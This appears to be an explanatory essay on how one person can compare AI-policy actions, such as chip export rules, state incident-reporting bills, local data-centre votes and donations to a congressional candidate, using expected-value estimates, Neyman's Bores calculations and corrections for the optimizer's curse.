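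His advice assumes that years will pass between human-level AI and superintelligence. In Forethought's 2027 case, AI would probably improve very quickly once it had taken over AI research. Governments would then have little time to pass anything new and would mostly have to rely on existing laws and agencies.

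## Ranking levers for one person, with a worked comparison

To choose between policies, you have to combine the size of each one's effect on AI with your influence over it. People do this by scoring whole problems, using a rule of thumb about which fights to join, or multiplying explicit estimates.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The scoring method began at Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* offers a more precise version for people choosing a career. It splits the good done by one more person or dollar into three ratios:

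- **importance** = good done / share of the problem solved
- **tractability** = share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- **neglectedness** = percentage increase in resources / extra person or dollar

When you multiply them, the share solved and the percentage increase cancel out, which leaves good done per extra person or dollar.

Suppose 50 people work on rules for reporting AI accidents. Solving the whole problem would be worth 1,000 units of good, and doubling the workforce would solve 10 percent of it. One more person is a 2 percent increase, which solves 0.2 percent of the problem and does 2 units of good. If 500 people already worked on it, one more would do only 0.2 units.

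Neglect is usually a good sign because the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities. But 80,000 Hours warns that this holds only if others have neglected the problem for bad reasons. Few scientists try to prevent the causes of ageing, for example, partly because many think it is very hard. In AI policy, few people work on California's incident form because few have heard of it, so it looks like a good opportunity. If few people work on a worldwide research ban, the reason may be that most expect it to fail.

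A problem can also be so neglected that it is hard to start on. *A cause can be too neglected* gives the example of rodents that people feed to pet snakes. A new campaign to help them would have no experts to learn from, a staff of beginners, and donors who had never heard of the problem. The formula fails completely if nobody works on a problem yet, because any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms.

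Political campaigns may not have the usual diminishing returns either. *Neglectedness is overrated* argues that each new supporter can make a cause more visible and harder for politicians to ignore, so the hundredth may add more than the tenth. The Michigan experiment suggests diminishing returns, since 65 calls had no detectably greater effect than 22. Both could be true if a few calls are enough to get one legislator's attention but changing a party's position takes a large movement.

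It is also easy to inflate the estimate by accident. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to rough calculations of this kind, describes people who measure the importance of a broad problem but count only the money spent on a narrow part of it. For example, someone could divide the value of getting all AI policy right by the 56 advocates Green-Lowe counted, leaving out more than $117 million of super PAC spending.

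The scores can help you decide whether to work on AI policy at all, but you need a finer method to choose between two bills. Scores for different problems can differ by a factor of 10,000, and 80,000 Hours doesn't believe the real differences are that large. It has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when one problem scores about 100 times higher than another.

### Pulling the rope sideways

*Policy Tug-O-War*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2007), offers a rule of thumb that requires no scoring. Hanson compared politics to a few ropes with a team at each end, such as supporters of higher taxes against supporters of lower taxes. He advised people who want to improve policy to pull the rope sideways by proposing changes that neither team has thought about.

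He gave three reasons. Few people will resist a sideways pull, since it doesn't threaten either team. Few will have considered it before, so there are more likely to be good ideas left to find. And on the main question, which clever people have argued about for decades, you have little reason to think you know better which way to pull. On taxes, for example, he would hold the total and the share paid by the rich constant, and ask whether this year's tax should depend on last year's income.

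Some readers later tested the image with a real rope and two teams of six. A thirteenth person who joined the weaker team seemed to make it the stronger one. When that person pulled sideways instead, the rope bent a little and the teams stayed where they were.

Friction probably explains this, because a sideways pull has to drag twelve people who are already digging in their heels. The result is weak evidence about legislatures, but it is a reminder that sideways moves are easy only if nobody resists. One participant in the discussion of the test offered a better reason to expect sideways moves to be easy in politics. When you join one team, the other sees it and works harder, but no one is organised to respond to a proposal that neither team was watching for.

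That advantage has shrunk for AI, because AI regulation is now a political fight of its own. Super PACs spent $27 million on the primary that Alex Bores lost, according to Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race*. Hanson warned that people try to translate every proposal into a position on the main question, and suspect you of disloyalty if they can't. People may now see even a technical change to a reporting law as taking a side for or against the AI industry.

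Some sideways moves are still available. For example, California, New York, Illinois and the EU could accept the same incident form, which would reduce paperwork for people who want AI to move fast and provide comparable data for people who worry about accidents. Hanson admits that it is harder to get support or attention for such ideas. Some may also be uncontested because they don't matter much.

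### Multiplying the estimates

An explicit estimate uses the quantities from earlier sections:

**value per hour = change in the chance of adoption × effect on AI per year in force × (2p − 1) × counterfactual years ÷ hours spent**

Here *p* is the probability that the policy does good. For a donation, the divisor is dollars instead of hours. It is easy to count the same doubt twice. If somebody else would pass the law next year anyway, that lowers the counterfactual years, so it shouldn't also lower the change in the chance of adoption.

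The most detailed published estimate of this type for AI policy concerns a candidate rather than a law. Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, guessed that $300 of advertising would win one extra vote, so $300,000 would win 1,000. He put the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6 percent, so each percentage point added to Bores's chance of winning would cost about $190,000. He thought money given on the campaign's first day was 2.5 times as useful, because it attracts endorsements, and took off 10 percent because opponents might spend more in response. These adjustments lowered the cost to $85,000 per percentage point.

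To estimate what a win was worth, Neyman multiplied four more numbers. He thought the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, was 5 percentage points lower if the US government made wise decisions about AI than if it made unwise ones. He attributed 10 percent of the government's importance to Congress and guessed that Bores would make Congress 2 percent better on AI. He then doubled the result because Bores might later hold higher office. The product is a 0.02 percentage point reduction in the risk, or 1 in 5,000.

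A commenter on Neyman's post converted this to $4 to $5 million for each hundredth of a percentage point of risk removed, and had seen $100 million suggested as the most worth paying for that reduction.

In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Dickens (2025) rebuilt the first half of the calculation with ranges in place of single numbers. His middle estimates for the cost of a percentage point ran from $36,000 to $380,000, compared with Neyman's $40,000 to $170,000. The result depended most on the cost of a vote, and he was so unsure of that cost that the top of his middle range was ten times the bottom. He also thought 10 percent was too small an allowance for opponents' spending. He noted that his check didn't cover the step from winning the seat to reducing the risk.

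The primary in June 2026 tested several of these assumptions:

| Neyman's view in October 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bores had a 20% chance of winning, and Micah Lasher 50 to 60% | Lasher won |
| Lasher would get about 35% of the vote and Bores 25% | They got about 39% and 35% |
| An extra vote would cost $300 | Neyman's own estimate in April was $700 |
| The industry's super PAC might spend around $2 million if Bores's fundraising drew it in | Leading the Future spent $8 million against him |
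| Bores would say little about AI | AI became one of his main issues |

A loss is weak evidence against a forecast that gave Bores only a 20 percent chance. The evidence against the cost assumptions is stronger. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, written two months before the vote, Neyman estimated that $3,500 would raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points, about a quarter of its effect on launch day. He had expected early money to be worth more, but he had also underestimated how much everyone would spend. The opposition's reaction was much larger than he had assumed, and it may not have had the effect he expected, since he thought the attacks had helped Bores by bringing him favourable press coverage.

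If about 90,000 people voted, as Neyman expected, Bores lost by roughly 3,700 votes. Making up that gap at $700 per vote would have cost about $2.6 million, assuming the price didn't rise further.

Nobody can check the value of a win, because Bores isn't in Congress. But the 2 percent improvement should be measured against whoever would otherwise hold the seat, and Lasher appears to have co-sponsored the RAISE Act. If he does half as much for AI safety as Bores would have, a Bores win was worth half as much. Neyman also thought Bores might be the only member of Congress to make AI safety a priority, but Scott Wiener has since won a seat.

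### Five uses of 500 hours

The same formula can compare policies. Suppose you have 500 hours, about a quarter of a working year, and want AI to develop more slowly so that safety researchers have more time. The benefit of each policy is how much it would delay frontier AI worldwide. Inputs marked † are invented, and the others come from estimates in earlier sections, many of which rest on assumptions.

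| Use of 500 hours | Change in chance of adoption | Delay per year in force | Chance it does good | Counterfactual years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National campaign for a law that slows frontier AI by 25% | 0.0011%† | 91 days | 65%† | 2† |
| State bill to make developers report AI escapes that injure nobody | 1.5%† | Worth 1 day† | 75%† | 1† |
| Local vote to block a 300-megawatt data centre | 1.5% | 0.16 days | 65%† | 1† |
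| Congressional staff work on a chip rule that cuts China's compute by 5%† | 1%† | Worth 1.8 days† | 65%† | 2† |
| National drive for 10% more federal AI research | 0.023%† | −0.16 days | 65%† | 1† |

The table assumes that each hour of organising for the state and national campaigns produces one message to a legislator. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that 500 messages would change 2.9 percent of state outcomes and 0.023 percent of federal ones. The table gives the state bill a 50 percent chance of reaching a final vote, and the slowdown law a 5 percent chance of reaching one and surviving a veto. Congress votes on budgets every year, so the estimate for the research drive needs no such reduction.

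For the local vote, Neyman guessed that a volunteer who calls or visits strangers wins one vote every 5 to 10 hours, or about 75 votes in 500 hours. Each vote has a 1 in 5,000 chance of deciding an evenly split race with 20,000 voters. If delaying 2.3 gigawatts of data centres slows AI by at most eleven days, delaying 300 megawatts slows it by at most 1.4 days. But only 11 percent of the capacity planned in places with moratoria faced a delay, so the expected slowdown is at most 0.16 days.

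A 5 percent cut in China's compute would slow Chinese developers by about nine days a year. Because Chinese models trail American ones, each of those days counts in the table as a fifth of a day at the frontier. The state bill barely slows anyone, so its benefit has to be converted into days of delay for comparison. The table uses the assumption that a year of better incident reports is worth as much as a one-day delay.

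| Use of 500 hours | Best guess | Least certain input | Range if only that input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export staff work | 16 minutes | Change in the rule's chances, 0.1% to 3% | 2 to 48 minutes |
| State reporting bill | 11 minutes | Value of a year's reports, 0.1 to 10 days | 1 to 106 minutes |
| Local data-centre vote | 1 minute | Capacity the vote delays, 0 to 1,200 megawatts | 0 to 37 minutes |
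| National slowdown campaign | 54 seconds | Chance of a final vote and no veto, 0.5% to 30% | 5 seconds to 5 minutes |
| Larger research budget | −1 second | Whether a lack of researchers limits progress | −86 seconds to −1 second |

Sixteen minutes is small because it averages a 99 percent chance of changing nothing with a 1 percent chance of a change worth about a day. That value of about a day already allows for doubt about whether the rule does good.

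The order of the top two depends on numbers nobody knows well. The state bill moves ahead of the chip rule if a year of reports is worth more than a day and a half of delay. The chip rule also loses its lead if you are 60 percent rather than 65 percent sure that it does good, which is a small change given the argument over Chinese self-reliance.

The local vote would rank first if it was certain to delay a 1,200-megawatt campus that a frontier developer needed. But the vote would also have to be close, and November's local votes went heavily against data centres.

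The national campaign has by far the largest possible effect but a very small chance of achieving it. To match the chip work, you would have to produce about 9,000 messages in the same 500 hours. Someone with a large audience spread over many states might manage that, but most organisers could not.

The research drive does slightly more harm than good for this person, because it speeds AI up. A narrower request looks much better. If the campaign asked for $40 million for safety research, and the field now receives $200 million a year†, safety research would progress about 10 percent faster, gaining about 35 days of progress in a year. Suppose a day of extra safety progress is worth as much as a day's delay, and you are 75 percent sure it does good. The same 500 hours would then be worth about six minutes of delay. The narrower request is close to what Hanson recommends, because it changes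 what the money is for instead of joining the argument over how much the government should spend.

You can also give money. At $50 an hour, 500 hours are worth $25,000. Neyman's self-described wild guess was that training programmes can create one additional career in AI governance for $500,000 to $1 million. If such a career lasts ten years, or about 20,000 hours, $25,000 pays for 500 to 1,000 hours of somebody else's work. Donating $25,000 may therefore achieve about as much as volunteering 500 hours, though a donor has less control over which policy the work supports.

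### The same levers for someone who wants AI faster

Now suppose you are 65 percent sure that faster AI is better. You could work on the same five decisions, usually on the other side:

| Decision | What you would do | Best guess of time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export rule | Work to loosen it | 16 minutes |
| Local data-centre vote | Support the data centre | 1 minute |
| National slowdown law | Oppose it | 54 seconds |
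| State reporting bill | Oppose it | 16 seconds |
| Federal research budget | Support the increase | 1 second |

The order barely changes, because the size of a lever's effect on speed doesn't depend on whether you like it. The exception is the state bill, which falls from second place to fourth. Its value came from the incident reports, and as a brake on AI it is very weak. (The 16 seconds assume it would slow the frontier by an hour a year, which is also invented.)

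People who want faster AI may still disagree about chip exports. Someone who wants progress regardless of where it happens would support selling more chips to China, while someone who wants the United States to stay ahead would support the same controls as many people who want AI slowed. The second person would count the 16 minutes with the opposite sign.

Neither would necessarily choose from this list. If a state sped up its grid connections enough to bring one gigawatt of data centres online a year earlier, AI could gain almost five extra days of progress. A 1 percent change† in the chance of that reform would be worth about 21 minutes, more than any of the five. Someone who cares only about safeguards would choose the reporting bill or the safety research grants.

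### Where such estimates go wrong

Multiplying guesses multiplies their errors. If each of five inputs could be three times too high or too low and the errors are unrelated, the product could easily be off by a factor of about 12. If the same optimism affects all five, the product could be 243 times too high. Errors this large are much bigger than the difference between most neighbouring rows in the tables, so the estimates are more useful for ruling out the worst options than for finding the best one.

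If you choose the option with the highest estimate, it will tend to disappoint you even if your estimates are right on average, as Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero and your estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so you will expect a benefit that doesn't exist. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* gives an example in which the error also changes the choice. One programme would save 350 lives and another 400, but if you overestimate the first by 100 and the second by 10, you will choose the worse one and expect it to save 450.

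Neyman called Bores one of the best donation opportunities he had ever encountered. Because his estimate stands out from many others, a donor should expect it to be too high, even if Neyman made no identifiable mistake.

A partial remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average for similar options, and to pull uncertain ones harder:

**adjusted estimate = average + (estimate − average) / (1 + (e/t)²)**

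Here *e* is the typical error of the estimate and *t* is how much the levers' true values vary. Suppose levers are worth 5 minutes on average and vary by about 5. A careful estimate of 15 minutes with a typical error of 5 falls to 10. A speculative estimate of 30 minutes with a typical error of 15 falls to 7.5, so the careful one now ranks higher. You have to guess the average and the variation too, but even a rough correction keeps the wildest estimate from automatically ranking first.

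Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous gain can make almost any campaign look worthwhile. A one in a billion chance of saving all 8 billion people alive works out at eight lives, but nobody can tell one in a billion from one in a trillion by intuition. The 1 in 5,000 chance of deciding a local vote is more trustworthy because it comes from a forecast that people can compare with past elections. It also helps to apply the same stakes to every option. If a national law might prevent extinction, a state reporting law might help prevent it too, so the 8 billion lives no longer decide the comparison.

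All these tables also leave out how well the work suits the person doing it. 80,000 Hours writes that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. The chip work and the state bill differ by a factor of 1.5, so the state bill is the better choice for anyone who is twice as good at organising as at drafting rules. Someone who hates calling strangers will probably give up after 50 of the 500 hours and not win the 75 votes.

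The chip work also requires a job. A congressional committee won't hire you for 500 hours, and you might spend many of those hours applying. Donating can also rule out a government job, because political donations are public. Neyman guessed that donating to Democrats had a 20 percent chance of keeping an AI policy researcher from getting a federal job they would otherwise get. He advised people who were seriously considering such a job not to donate to Bores.

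### Funding technical research instead

Policy work also competes with uses of time and money outside politics. Giving the $25,000 to technical safety research, a field that receives $200 million a year†, would increase its funding by 0.0125 percent. With the usual elasticity of 0.5, that buys about 33 minutes of extra safety progress, or 26 if you are 90 percent sure† that the research does good. That is more than any of the five policy options would buy.

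The estimate assumes a new grant is as productive as the average one. Neyman thinks billionaires have already funded much of the best technical work. If new grants are only a third as productive, the 26 minutes fall to about nine, which is less than the figure for the state bill. The estimate also assumes that developers use what the researchers discover.

Neyman came to a very different conclusion, estimating in late 2025 that donations to Bores were about 25 times better than donations to standard AI safety charities. Part of his reasoning was that Bores in Congress could be expected to direct about $50 million a year of extra government money to technical safety research, or $100 million over a two-year term. At the launch-day price of $85,000, raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point would then add an expected $1 million of research funding, 12 times what the same donation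 would fund directly.

By April a percentage point cost nearly $350,000, which cuts the ratio to about three. Neyman also expected the government's grants to be less useful than safety donors' grants. If they were a third as useful, the two options would be about equal on this measure. He counted other benefits of a win, but the $50 million is a guess about how much one new House member could get into a federal budget.

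For someone who wants AI faster, funding research directly is a much worse alternative. If half of the four big companies' capital spending goes to AI, another $25,000 would bring progress forward by about one second.
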